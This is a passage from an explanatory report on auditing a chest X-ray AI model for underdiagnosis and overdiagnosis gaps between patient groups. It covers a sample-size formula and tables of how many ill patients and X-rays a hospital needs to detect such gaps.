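The hospital can then calculate the underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates for each group at the threshold in use. It needs both rates to identify the likely cause of a disparity. If a group has more missed disease but fewer false alarms than other groups, the cause is probably the threshold. If it has more of both errors, the model is probably worse at ranking that group's X-rays by likelihood of disease, which a new threshold cannot fix.

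The number of ill patients limits what such a check can find. Walston and colleagues give a formula for two groups of equal size. With error rates $u_1$ and $u_2$ and their average $\bar u$, the number of ill patients needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar u(1-\bar u)}+0.84\sqrt{u_1(1-u_1)+u_2(1-u_2)}\right]^2}{(u_1-u_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column of the table assumes that 12% of X-rays are abnormal, as at the English trust.

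| Underdiagnosis rates | Ill patients per group | X-rays per group |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5% and 13.8% (Black and white women, 2020 models) | 136 | 1,100 |
| 25% and 19% (Black and white patients, Glocker and colleagues) | 746 | 6,100 |
| 15% and 5% | 140 | 1,140 |

These are numbers of patients, each counted once regardless of how many X-rays they had. By the same standard, Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to compare men with women.

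Gaps are even harder to detect for small minorities. At the English trust, 7% of patients with a known ethnicity were not white. Because the comparison group is large, about 390 ill patients from minorities would be enough to detect a gap of 25% against 19%, but finding them would take more than 40,000 X-rays. A hospital could pool its results with those of others that use the same version and threshold, provided it also analyses each hospital's results separately, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.
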